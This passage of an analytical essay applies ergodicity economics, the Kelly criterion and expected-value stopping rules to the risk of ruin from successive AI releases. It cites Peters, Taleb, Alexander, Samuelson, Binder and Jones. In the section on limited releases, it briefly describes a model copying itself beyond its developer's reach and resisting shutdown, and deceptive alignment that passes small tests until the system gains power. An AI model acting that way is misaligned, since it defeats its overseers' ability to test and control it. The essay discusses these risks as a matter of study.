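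The series with ruin is worse than Peters's coin in one respect. Every surviving world gets richer at every step, so its people see no losses before ruin, whereas Peters's typical player can see himself getting poorer and leave with whatever remains.

### The argument against averaging

Applied to AI, the argument from ergodicity goes like this:

1. Humanity has one history and cannot share gains and losses with the other histories it might have had.
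2. Ruin ends that history.
3. An average over possible histories is a good guide only if somebody can collect the average, by sharing with others or by playing for long enough.
4. So an average over possible histories is the wrong guide to a gamble that risks ruin.

An insurer with a million houses on its books receives something close to the average, but humanity has only one history and can't pool its risk across many worlds. Collins illustrates the difference with a population in which each individual has 1.5 offspring on heads and 0.6 on tails. If every descendant tosses a separate coin, the population grows by about 5% a generation. If all the descendants depend on the same toss each generation, they eventually die out. An irreversible AI catastrophe would be a shared toss, because it would hit every country and company together.

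Ruin by definition ends a world's history, so choosing by the average over many worlds can lead to strange decisions. In one well-known thought experiment, a button has a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending the world. Each press raises expected happiness by 2%. After ten presses, expected happiness is 22% higher, but the chance that the world has survived is 0.12%.

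The weak point is the claim that an average matters only if somebody can collect it. The 39.5% risk over fifty steps is the share of possible histories that end in ruin, which is also an average nobody can collect. If averages over possible histories were worthless, that figure would be too. Peters can appeal to what happens with probability one in an endless series, but over fifty steps survival and ruin are both quite possible, and working out how likely each is requires comparing possible histories.

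The expected value is an average over all the histories, so it doesn't show how unevenly the gains are spread among them. This may matter little to a gambler who can come back tomorrow, but it matters a great deal if most of the histories contain nothing.

### Taleb's case for refusing any risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go much further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their argument about genetically modified crops covers any action that might do irreversible harm everywhere. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the possible harm is local, as they think it is for small amounts of nuclear power. If the possible harm is global ruin, they want whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe, however large the benefits.

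Taleb and colleagues argue that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", partly because such risks can be repeated. Someone who finds a tiny risk of ruin reasonable once has the same grounds for taking it again, and even a risk of one in ten thousand leads to ruin if people take it often enough. Their conclusion is too strong for a limited number of gambles, since fifty at one in ten thousand carry a total risk of only 0.5%. But repetition is still a good objection to a developer who defends each release only by saying that its individual risk is small.

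Their other reason is that ruin is permanent. They measure harm by adding up destruction over all the time it persists, so permanent destruction counts as an infinite loss, and any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit.

Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes it impossible to compare options by their expected loss. A one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin becomes exactly as bad as a one-in-two chance. Building no more AI has an infinite expected loss too, because an asteroid or a pandemic could still cause ruin. The loss is also probably finite. If other dangers carried a constant 0.01% risk of ending humanity each year, humanity's expected future would be 10,000 years, so ruin would be a large but finite loss.

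Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that the Earth has survived for billions of years. That is sensible, but a new technology has no such record, so somebody still has to decide how small its risk must be to count as zero.

### The reply from expected utility theory

Many economists think Peters's coin shows only that maximising expected money is foolish, which Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much it is worth to the person choosing, and recommends the option with the highest average utility. A common choice of utility function is the logarithm, which is concave, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. For a player with $100, one toss of the coin then has an average utility of (ln 150 + ln 60)/2, or 4.55,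 while keeping the money has a utility of ln 100, or 4.61, so expected utility theory is enough to explain refusing the bet, without ergodicity.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) make this reply at length in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They were responding to Peters's *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), which accuses expected utility theory of "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". They argue that the theory assumes nothing about processes over time. It compares probability distributions over outcomes, and applies just as well to a choice one person makes once. Nobody has to receive the average utility. Anyone deciding under uncertainty has to imagine outcomes that will never happen, and this requires no belief in parallel universes.

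Expected utility theory can be applied to repeated gambles by treating a finite series as one large gamble. Two tosses of Peters's coin amount to a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. Someone can likewise treat fifty AI releases as a single gamble with a 39.5% chance of ruin and apply the utility function to the world's final state.

The two approaches often agree in practice. Peters and Adamou (2018) explain in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that a person with logarithmic utility behaves exactly like someone who maximises growth in a multiplicative game, and that the same is true of linear utility in an additive game. The approaches differ in where the utility function comes from. In expected utility theory it expresses a person's own attitude to risk, whereas in Peters's theory the type of game determines it, so everyone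 who faces the same game should choose alike.

Doctor and colleagues give an example in which maximising the average growth rate leads to a very bad choice. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent at the end. The second multiplies it by ten every round, except that each round has a one-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ instead. More than 99.9% of the time, the second process leaves the person with $10 million. Practically everyone would choose it, even though the first has the higher average growth rate.

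A defender of Peters could answer that the disaster in the second process is bound to happen if the rounds continue long enough, but three rounds is not long enough, and fifty AI releases may not be either. Logarithmic utility gives the same bad advice here, but expected utility theory has the advantage of letting a person choose another function. Another economist, Toda (2023), complains that Peters never defines the problem he is trying to solve.

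The economists seem to be right about the narrow question of what expected utility theory assumes, but their reply is less helpful about ruin than it seems, because a concave utility function does not guarantee caution. Someone whose utility is the square root of the world's happiness would refuse the button with the 51% chance of doubling, since pressing it would multiply their expected utility by 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72. But if the button had a 90% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of ending the world, pressing it would multiply their expected utility by 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. That person would press, and would have the same reason to press again every time, even though the world's chance of surviving 200 presses is less than one in a billion.

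An upper limit on utility would eventually stop this person, because another doubling would add too little to justify a 10% risk. But diminishing value is harder to accept for lives than for money. A second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first, whereas many people think that saving a second million lives matters as much as saving the first. Anyone who holds that view about all future people, and maximises the expected total, has to press even the 51% button. Expected utility theory allows people to refuse gambles that risk ruin but does not require them to.

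### The Copenhagen experiment

Peters's theory also predicts that people will become more cautious when gains and losses multiply. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 people in Copenhagen. Participants started each of two days with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. On one day, images on a screen added or subtracted fixed sums of up to 428 kroner. On the other, the images multiplied the participant's money by factors from about a half to about two. After learning what the images did, participants made 312 choices a day between pairs of 50:50 gambles. At the end of each day, the experimenters applied ten randomly selected outcomes to the participant's money.

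The prediction was that participants would score 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, on a scale of risk aversion where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility. In an earlier preprint of the study, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) reported estimates of 0.15 and 1.15, with an average rise of 1.001 per person.

That is a very good match, but the more direct evidence is mixed. Linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in only 25 of each day's 312 choices. On the multiplicative day, participants chose the logarithmic option in 72% of these. On the additive day they split almost evenly, although under the theory they should have favoured the linear option. The preprint's claims are limited to the people and games in the experiment.

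Doctor and colleagues propose another explanation. Participants received only the final payout, and the effect of each choice on it was harder to work out when the changes were multiplicative. People tend to dislike unclear odds, so this could have made participants more cautious whatever their utility function was.

Later experiments answer part of this objection. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) report that *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found the extra caution only in people who had to decide quickly. Skjold and colleagues, who include Peters, ran a larger version with 58 participants, who could see their current wealth and how it changed after every choice. Their preregistered analysis favoured the ergodicity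 model over one in which each person has a single, stable utility function.

People probably become more cautious in multiplicative games, but this is little help in understanding ruin, because nobody in the Copenhagen study could lose their own money and no sequence of multiplications could reduce a participant's balance to zero. Even a perfect description of how people gamble with a few hundred dollars would not establish how anyone should gamble with the whole future.

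### How much risk of ruin is too much?

Peters's growth rate cannot distinguish a small risk of ruin from a large one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of ruin gives a series an average growth rate of minus infinity. A developer whose releases each carry a 1% risk therefore has the same growth rate as one whose releases each carry a risk of one in a trillion. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods were not developed for a bet after which the player drops dead.

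In the earlier illustration, each step brings a 10% gain and a 1% risk of ruin. If developers stop after ten steps, the expected value is 2.3 times the starting value and the risk of ruin is 9.6%. If they continue to fifty steps, the expected value is 71 times the starting value, but the risk of ruin is 39.5%. Someone who looks only at expected value would see a thirtyfold increase and miss that the chance of losing everything had quadrupled. Over several hundred steps, they would miss that ruin had become almost certain.

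Ergodicity explains why anyone choosing between the two plans has to consider the second figure. It doesn't determine whether 9.6% is acceptable or whether the extra gains are worth the other thirty percentage points. To decide that, they have to judge how much worse ruin would be than a poorer world that survives.

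## The Kelly criterion and bets that stake everything

The Kelly criterion gives the share of their money a gambler should stake on each bet to make their wealth grow fastest in the long run. It never recommends staking everything on a bet that might lose, and the blogger Scott Alexander has used this to argue that people should judge AI differently from earlier technologies. His argument depends on whether developing a dangerous technology really means staking everything, which is partly determined by what developers and governments do.

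### How much to stake on a good bet

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire before betting closes. If the wire never garbles a result, the gambler can bet everything on every game and double their money each time. If the wire sometimes garbles a result, betting everything still gives the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing so will eventually go broke with probability one. Kelly therefore looked for the fraction of wealth to bet that makes it grow fastest.

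Take an even-money bet, which pays a winner as much as they staked. Let p be the chance of winning and q = 1 − p the chance of losing. (Kelly's own p and q are the other way round.) A gambler who stakes a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over a long series, wins make up a share p of the rounds, so the logarithm of wealth grows each round by an average of:

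g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

This is the time average that Peters wants gamblers to maximise. At its highest point the slope is zero:

p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = 0

p(1 − f) = q(1 + f)

f = p − q

The last line uses p + q = 1. The slope falls as f rises, so this point is a maximum. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of their wealth, and with a 50% chance or less they should stake nothing.

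If a winning bet pays b times the stake, the same method gives f = p − q/b. As b grows, f rises towards p but never exceeds it. Someone with a 75% chance of winning should therefore never stake more than 75% of their bankroll, however large the prize. This matters for AI because people often defend large risks by pointing to enormous benefits.

### Alexander's casino

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (March 2023), Alexander describes a gambler who starts with $1,000 and has a 75% chance of winning each even-money bet. The Kelly stake is 0.75 − 0.25, or half the gambler's money. The table shows the results of other stakes. Typical growth is the long-run rate for a single gambler.

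| Stake each round | Growth in mean wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 14.0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% |
| 100% | 50% | loses everything |

The gambler's mean wealth keeps rising with the stake, but typical growth peaks when they stake half their wealth. Above a stake of about 84%, the typical gambler loses money even though the bet is strongly in their favour.

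If the gambler stakes everything five times, their mean wealth rises to about $7,600. But they have a 76% chance of ending with nothing, and that mean comes entirely from the 24% chance of ending with $32,000. If they stake half each time, as the Kelly criterion recommends, the mean is only about $3,050, but the median is about $2,530, and they would still have $31 after five losses in a row. The Kelly stake is still risky, since it leaves them a 37% chance of finishing with less than they started with.

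### From the casino to civilisation

Alexander was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had warned that opponents of AI might repeat the mistake of campaigners against nuclear power. Aaronson thought those campaigners had tried to prevent disasters but caused the world to burn more fossil fuel.

Alexander accepts much of this. His first premise is that technology is a good bet. People who invent fuels, refrigerants and medicines sometimes cause harm, but a world that tries such things does far better than one that never does. His second premise, from the Kelly criterion, is that one should never bet everything, even on an excellent bet. His third is that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. The good record of technology in general is therefore not enough to justify such a technology.

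He compares two worlds that each try ten technologies, with even odds of each going well or badly. In the first, the technologies are like nuclear power. Some people die in accidents, and everyone else benefits from the technologies that worked. In the second, the technologies are like AI, and any failure kills everyone. The second world's chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

The 1 in 1,024 figure assumes that each technology has a 50% chance of going well, and several readers objected that this was far too pessimistic. At 99%, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 90%. But the comparison between the two worlds holds at any odds short of certainty, because only the first world can learn from its failures.

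### A good record from small stakes

Few people in this debate deny that technology has been a good bet so far, but almost all of that record comes from technologies whose failures left plenty of people to repair the damage. For instance, some early refrigerants thinned the ozone layer, and governments then phased them out. Winning many bets with a tenth of one's money is evidence about the odds, but it doesn't show whether to stake the rest.

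Kelly's formula also needs a value for p. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has one for AI. Insurers can use data on similar past events, and poker players can use an exact model of the game. Neither exists for AI risk, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

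A gambler who overestimates the chance of winning can lose money even when every bet is favourable. Suppose Alexander's gambler believes the chance is 75% when it is really 60%. They stake half their money when they should stake a fifth, and their wealth typically shrinks by about 3.3% a round. Many people who use the Kelly criterion bet only half the Kelly stake, a rule known as "half Kelly", which gives up some growth for a good deal of safety. A developer who can only stake everything or nothing cannot reduce the stake to allow for misjudged odds.

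### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades attacking the second premise, that a good bet should never take the whole stake. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he granted that a Kelly bettor would almost certainly end up richer than he would if both played long enough. He still declined to bet that way because he bet to suit his own taste for risk.

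Maximising long-run growth means maximising the average logarithm of wealth, but only some people value money logarithmically. In Alexander's casino, someone whose utility is the square root of their wealth should stake 80% of it on each bet, while someone whose utility is minus one divided by their wealth should stake about 27%. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything on each bet.

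Repetition alone gives a person who cares only about the mean no reason to hold back. Over the five rounds in the casino, staking everything gives a mean of $7,600, while staking half gives $3,050. The person would need some further reason to mind the 76% chance that staking everything leaves them with nothing. People often argue instead that the Kelly criterion is for repeated bets and that staking everything makes sense only for a single bet. *Kelly Bets on Civilization* drew a version of this argument in reply, but *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* counts it among the bad arguments for the criterion.

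Kelly largely agreed. He wrote that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued "being broke or possessing a fortune". His stronger result assumes that the game never ends. In that case, a Kelly bettor eventually gets ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction and stays ahead.

A Kelly bettor can lose almost everything even after hundreds of favorable bets. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends the criterion but concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. In his simulation, gamblers start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, but the worst result was $18. Betting half the Kelly amount cut the median to about $8,000 and raised the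 worst result to $145. It also reduced the share of gamblers who made no profit from 13% to under 5%.

*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, L. Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) generalizes Paul Samuelson's objection. It shows that when one decision governs growth over a long period, the best choice for most utility functions depends on outcomes that almost never happen. A fairly bold investor's choice depends on unusually good runs of luck, and a very cautious investor's on unusually bad ones. The Kelly bettor is the exception, and can plan for a typical run.

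In Alexander's casino, a gambler who stakes half their money on each of 100 bets will typically win about 75 of them. But more than half of their mean wealth at the end comes from the roughly 1 in 7,300 series with at least 90 wins. A gambler who cares only about the mean is in effect planning for those rare series.

Eden and her co-authors say that their model also covers populations, where ruin means extinction, but they take no position on whether people should base their decisions on such unlikely outcomes. Samuelson's objection therefore leaves Alexander's second premise as good advice for people with a certain attitude to loss, which the mathematics doesn't require everyone to share. Many people who wouldn't apply logarithmic utility to their savings might still think that humanity's survival calls for at least that much caution.

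### When the only stake is everything

Kelly's derivation has two requirements that he calls essential. Gamblers must be able to choose how much to stake, and they must be able to reinvest their winnings. If developing a technology means staking everything, the first requirement fails, and the gambler can only accept or decline the bet. Any chance of losing then makes the growth rate from taking the bet minus infinity, as it does in Peters's theory.

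A Kelly bettor would have to refuse a bet that stakes everything, even at odds of a million to one in their favour. Applied to technology, this rule would forbid almost every new invention, because hardly any carries exactly zero risk of global disaster. Alexander acknowledges that even the first vaccination had a minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he does not conclude that nobody should have tried it. He argues that people should weigh risks of this kind differently, which is sensible, but the Kelly criterion does not provide a way to do so.

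The criterion also gives strange results when a bet risks almost everything. Suppose a step has a 99% chance of making the world 10% better off, and otherwise destroys a share of everything people value. If that share is half, typical growth is 9.1% a step. If it is 99.99%, typical growth is still slightly positive, at about 0.2%, so the step is still better than doing nothing by this criterion. Measured in people, that is a 1% chance of reducing the world's population to about 800,000. The criterion implies that this gamble is acceptable but a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everyone is not, which is hard to believe.

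Refusing the technology also risks losing everything. One reader of Alexander's post argued that giving up a technology is the real 100% bet, because it stakes humanity's future on a single course. Another pointed out that a one-in-a-million risk from AI should hardly affect anyone's decisions if nuclear war has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century. Because any such danger gives refusal, like development, a score of minus infinity, the Kelly criterion cannot rank the two options. Comparing them requires a utility function that gives extinction a finite value.

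But refusing is usually a much smaller bet than those readers suggest, because people can reverse it. If nuclear war has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation over a century, spread evenly, then waiting ten years exposes people to about a 1% risk. That risk counts against waiting only if AI would have removed the danger from the start. Waiting also forgoes whatever good AI would have done in the meantime, such as earlier cures, and for people who die during those years the loss is permanent. These losses can be large, but the survivors can still build AI after ten years, whereas if people build it now and it destroys them, they can't go back and wait.

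### Can an AI step stake less than everything?

Other readers turned Kelly against Alexander. AI research, one of them argued, is a million separate projects, and the Kelly criterion favours doing some of the research, seeing how it goes and then doing more. This is a fair description of how a gambler should treat a good bet. (The Kelly bettor does not raise their stake as a share of wealth merely because they have been winning, though. The share changes only if the wins improve their estimate of the odds.)

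For AI, the reply works only if a smaller project puts less at stake. A gambler who replaces one total bet with ten successive bets, each a tenth of their remaining money, keeps 35% of it even after losing all ten. Suppose a developer instead divides a step with a 10% risk of ruin into ten steps that each carry a risk of about 1.05%. The chance of surviving all ten is still 90%, and each step still puts everything at stake. Smaller steps give people more chances to notice a warning and stop, which makes ruin less likely but no less severe.

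A limited release is a small stake only if the harm grows with the size of the release and people can withdraw the model once they see the harm. Many accidents meet both conditions. If a model gives bad medical advice or deletes customers' files, a company that starts with a few thousand users will probably hear about the fault before millions of people are using the model.

Kelly uses an example to show how much a fresh supply of money matters. A gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar each time, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet the next week. A company that tests a model on a system it can rebuild from backups is in much the same position. It can risk losing the whole system because it has kept everything else out of the model's reach.

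A company can limit the size of the harm from some kinds of misuse more than others. To reduce the harm from hacking, it can offer a model first to vetted security firms, which can repair flaws before attackers learn to find them, and it can cut off customers who abuse their access. But one customer with a biological weapon could do enormous harm, and limiting access makes that disaster less likely but not much smaller. If the company publishes the model's weights, it also can't withdraw access later.

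Loss of control fits the Kelly criterion worst. If a model could copy itself beyond its developer's reach and resist attempts to stop it, the number of customers would matter little. A training run may have no users, and internal deployment has few, but internal deployment puts the model close to the company's code and research, where it might have the best opportunity to cause a loss of control.

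Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this danger would progress that far. They expect organisations to require AI systems to perform reliably on minor tasks before giving them power over important ones. In their view, then, ordinary caution about adoption already divides one large bet into many small ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

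The difficult case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Such a system would pass every minor test, so its record on small tasks would be weak evidence of what it would do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deceit, and that other safeguards, such as financial controls, are outside the model.

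They may be right, and these defences are worth having in any case. But most of them reduce the chance of losing control, not the amount that would be lost. The inspection also has to work on systems that are getting better at telling a test from real use. Until someone can show that an escaped model could do only limited damage, it seems safer to assume that losing control would mean losing everything, and not to count a small release as a small bet.

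### Resilience as a smaller stake

How much people lose in a disaster also depends on conditions outside the model. A cyberattack that is a nuisance to a hospital with working backups might be a catastrophe for one without them. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable or resilient a country is to advanced AI, partly because pre-release tests poorly predict the harm a model will do once many people use it.

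Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition of resilience as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They want resilience both to make harm less severe when it happens and to make it less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights. Making harm less severe reduces the stake in Kelly's sense. For example, detecting a new pathogen early might mean that an outbreak that could have killed hundreds of millions of people kills thousands.

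*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an earlier case for this kind of work. It observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding dangerous capabilities and controlling how developers build and release models. It proposed that society also prepare to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and remedy their effects. It applied this proposal to people losing control to AI decision-makers as well as to misuse.

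In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risk. They want it to become central, with alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. This is partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences cannot depend on keeping those models from people who would misuse them. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people discuss building and aligning AI in concrete detail but say little about preparing society to absorb it.

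Kapoor and colleagues criticise those who treat slower progress as the main protection, but they accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. A government could use a two-year delay to build resilience by improving its ability to detect outbreaks and repairing weak software in power grids and hospitals. Misuse of the next model would then do less harm, even though the model itself would be no safer.

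Many of these measures would be worth taking whatever happens with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They acknowledge that other measures involve a trade-off. Releasing open models, for instance, could spread the means of defence and prevent a few companies from holding too much power, but might also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

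For open models, that readiness may not help much. A government can stop further releases, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded. A policy meant to make misuse more survivable could therefore remove one of the few ways to contain a model that turned out to be dangerous in itself. Funding outbreak detection or hospital backups doesn't carry this risk.

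## When one more step is worth its risk

A developer who assigns extinction a finite value, which the Kelly criterion does not do, can compare the risks of building more powerful AI with the risks of refusing to build it, and can work out when to stop. The simplest choice is to value extinction at zero, which counts the loss of everything good but adds no further penalty.

### A rule for stopping

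Suppose the next step carries a risk p of ruin. Let V(now) be the value of the world's prospects if development stops here, and V(next) their value if the step goes well and development stops after it. A developer who cares only about expected value should take the step if:

(1 − p) × V(next) > V(now)

In other words, the step has to improve the world's prospects by more than p/(1 − p). For a 2% risk, that is 2.04%.

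For example, a world's prospects might be worth 100 today, 120 after one successful step, 130 after two, 134 after three and 135 after four. Each step carries a 2% risk.

| Step | Value of stopping before it | Expected value of taking it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 0.98 × 120 = 117.6 | Go on |
| 2nd | 120 | 0.98 × 130 = 127.4 | Go on |
| 3rd | 130 | 0.98 × 134 = 131.3 | Go on |
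| 4th | 134 | 0.98 × 135 = 132.3 | Stop |

The developer should stop at 134, after three steps and a cumulative risk of about 5.9%. At the start, that plan has an expected value of 0.98³ × 134, or 126.1. Stopping one step earlier gives 124.9, and stopping one step later gives 124.5.

The fourth step is as dangerous as the first, but the first improves the world's prospects by 20% and the fourth by less than 1%, and by then there is more to lose. So being as safe as the last release is not enough to justify a new one.

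### When looking one step ahead is enough

The rule looks only at the next step. If that step is worth taking on its own, then stopping before it is a mistake, provided the developer really can stop afterwards. (Customers who come to depend on a model, or investors who expect a successor, can make that harder.)

The rule can also make a developer stop too early. Suppose the value is 100 now, 101 after one successful step and 130 after two. One step lowers the expected value to 99, so a developer following the rule would stop, but two steps raise it to 124.9. Values might follow this pattern if the first model is of little use except for building the second.

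Looking only one step ahead gives the best plan if every step after the first failing one would also fail the test. In the table, the fourth step fails because 0.98 × 135 is less than 134. If the fifth step also fails, its expected value is less than 135, so taking both steps is worth less than 0.98 × 135, and therefore less than stopping at 134. The same reasoning applies to any number of further steps. Later steps will keep failing if the percentage gains keep shrinking and the risks don't decrease.

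Judging each step on its own can mislead a developer who learns about the risk along the way. In the earlier case, there is a 10% chance that every step carries a 10% risk of ruin and a 90% chance that all the steps are harmless. If each step improves the world's prospects by 0.9%, the first one fails the test, because its risk is 1%. Yet all fifty together multiply the expected value by about 1.41, since each safe step makes the next one look safer. A developer who looked fifty steps ahead would therefore continue, accepting a 10% chance of ruin.

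### The risk of standing still

The example so far assumes that stopping is safe. Suppose instead that holding at 134 leaves the world exposed to a 3% chance of ruin from some other source, such as an engineered pandemic, and that the fourth step would remove this background risk. Holding is now worth 0.97 × 134, or 130.0, while the step is still worth 132.3. Taking the step is now the right choice, even though its own risk hasn't changed.

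Whether to take the step depends on how much of the background risk it removes. If it removed only one of the three percentage points, taking it would be worth 0.98 × 0.98 × 135, or 129.7, and the developer should hold after all. A new model might add to the background risk, for instance by helping people design pathogens. Rivals who continue are another reason holding may not be safe.

Background risk usually builds up year by year, so a developer can also wait for the step to become safer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) calculates that waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe deployment is growing, in percentage terms, faster than the background risk accumulates. If the deployment risk falls by about a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to deploy a superintelligent system is when its deployment risk has fallen to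 about 1%.

The deployment risk worth accepting depends heavily on the background risk. If the background risk is 1% a year, deploying is worthwhile once the deployment risk is down to about 9%. Binder points out that a government threatened by nuclear war might think mostly of its own survival, and would then accept more risk than is good for humanity. A new safety technique could therefore do harm. If it cut the deployment risk from 12% to 8%, it might lead that government to deploy when humanity would do better to wait.

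Binder also shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually deploy superintelligence no matter how dangerous it is, because extinction is otherwise certain. This result is correct in the model, but it assumes that only superintelligence could lower the background risk. Better vaccines or fewer nuclear weapons would also lower it.

### The developer who never stops

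In the table, the gains shrink until a step is no longer worth its risk. If each step instead improves the world's prospects by more than p/(1 − p), every step is worth its risk to a risk-neutral developer (one who cares only about expected value). With a 2% risk and a 3% gain, for example, each step multiplies the expected value by 0.98 × 1.03, or 1.0094.

Stopping after 101 steps is then better than stopping after 100, and stopping after 102 is better still, so there is no best place to stop. But a developer who always takes the better option never stops, and never stopping is worth nothing because ruin is certain. The chance of surviving 100 steps is 13%, and of surviving 500 about 1 in 24,000.

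*How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, uses a similar argument to conclude that the point at which people refuse further risk "has to be now", because extinction is practically guaranteed if they can always push that point back. That doesn't follow, since in the table the right place to stop is three steps away and doesn't move as the developer approaches it. The argument is sound against a developer who promises to stop after one more release when the reasons for that release will be just as good next time.

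Value may have an upper limit, in which case the developer would eventually have to stop. If the world's prospects could never be worth more than ten times what they are worth today, the developer would run out of gains above 2.04% after at most 113 steps. But the stop may come very late. As long as every step passes the test, the chance of survival multiplied by the value reached is at least the starting value, so a limit of ten times today's value allows a total risk of up to 90%. If the best possible world were only a tenth better than this one, the total risk could never exceed about 9%.

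Risk aversion doesn't always make a developer stop either. A developer with the square-root utility from the button example would never stop if each step carried a 2% risk and brought a 5% gain. With logarithmic utility, the developer would eventually stop, because each 5% gain adds the same amount of utility while the total utility at risk keeps growing.

A developer could also cap the total risk. With a cap of 5%, the developer in the table would stop after two steps, at 130, regardless of the gains expected from later steps. A developer can apply a cap without estimating the value of future worlds, but someone still has to choose the number.

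### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has applied a similar stopping rule to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year while carrying a 1% or 2% yearly risk of killing everyone. (Jones says these risks are "completely made up".) Society decides how long to run it, and the survivors keep their higher consumption for ever. Another year is worth the risk as long as:

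yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

A year of life in the United States is typically valued at $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. At a 1% risk, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should go on. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, so society should shut the AI down at once.

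If the risk is 1%, it is time to stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life becomes worth more years of consumption as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose. The speed of this change depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is logarithmic when the coefficient is 1 and has an upper limit when it is above 1.

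| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the model with logarithmic utility, society should accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. But doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from forty years of AI development to none. No one can currently tell those two risks apart, so the model can't determine whether to continue, and is more useful for finding out what the decision depends on.

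Adding future generations to this version would change nothing, because they would share in the gains as well as the loss.

With a coefficient of 2, utility has an upper limit, and the average American already has six-sevenths of it. Extra consumption therefore can't justify a one-off extinction risk above one in seven. In a second version of the model, which allows for the growth that would happen without AI, even immediate infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Under logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

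In Jones's model, longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. If AI brings 10% growth and the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, the highest acceptable one-off risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, that rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way extra consumption does. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and on that view the acceptable risk is lower than the model's figures.

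### Two logarithms

Kelly and Jones both use a logarithm, but they value the worst outcome differently. Kelly's gambler should never stake everything, whatever the odds, because going broke counts as minus infinity. In Jones's model, a one-in-three chance of extinction can be acceptable because death has a utility of zero, and a constant added to the logarithm of consumption gives life today a utility of 6.

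After a 55-fold rise in consumption, utility is 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, which is more than a guaranteed 6. This scale puts death at 0, which makes it exactly as good as living on about $100 a year. The logarithm doesn't determine how bad extinction is, so someone who thinks it is much worse than that should give it a number below 0, and will then accept a smaller risk.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

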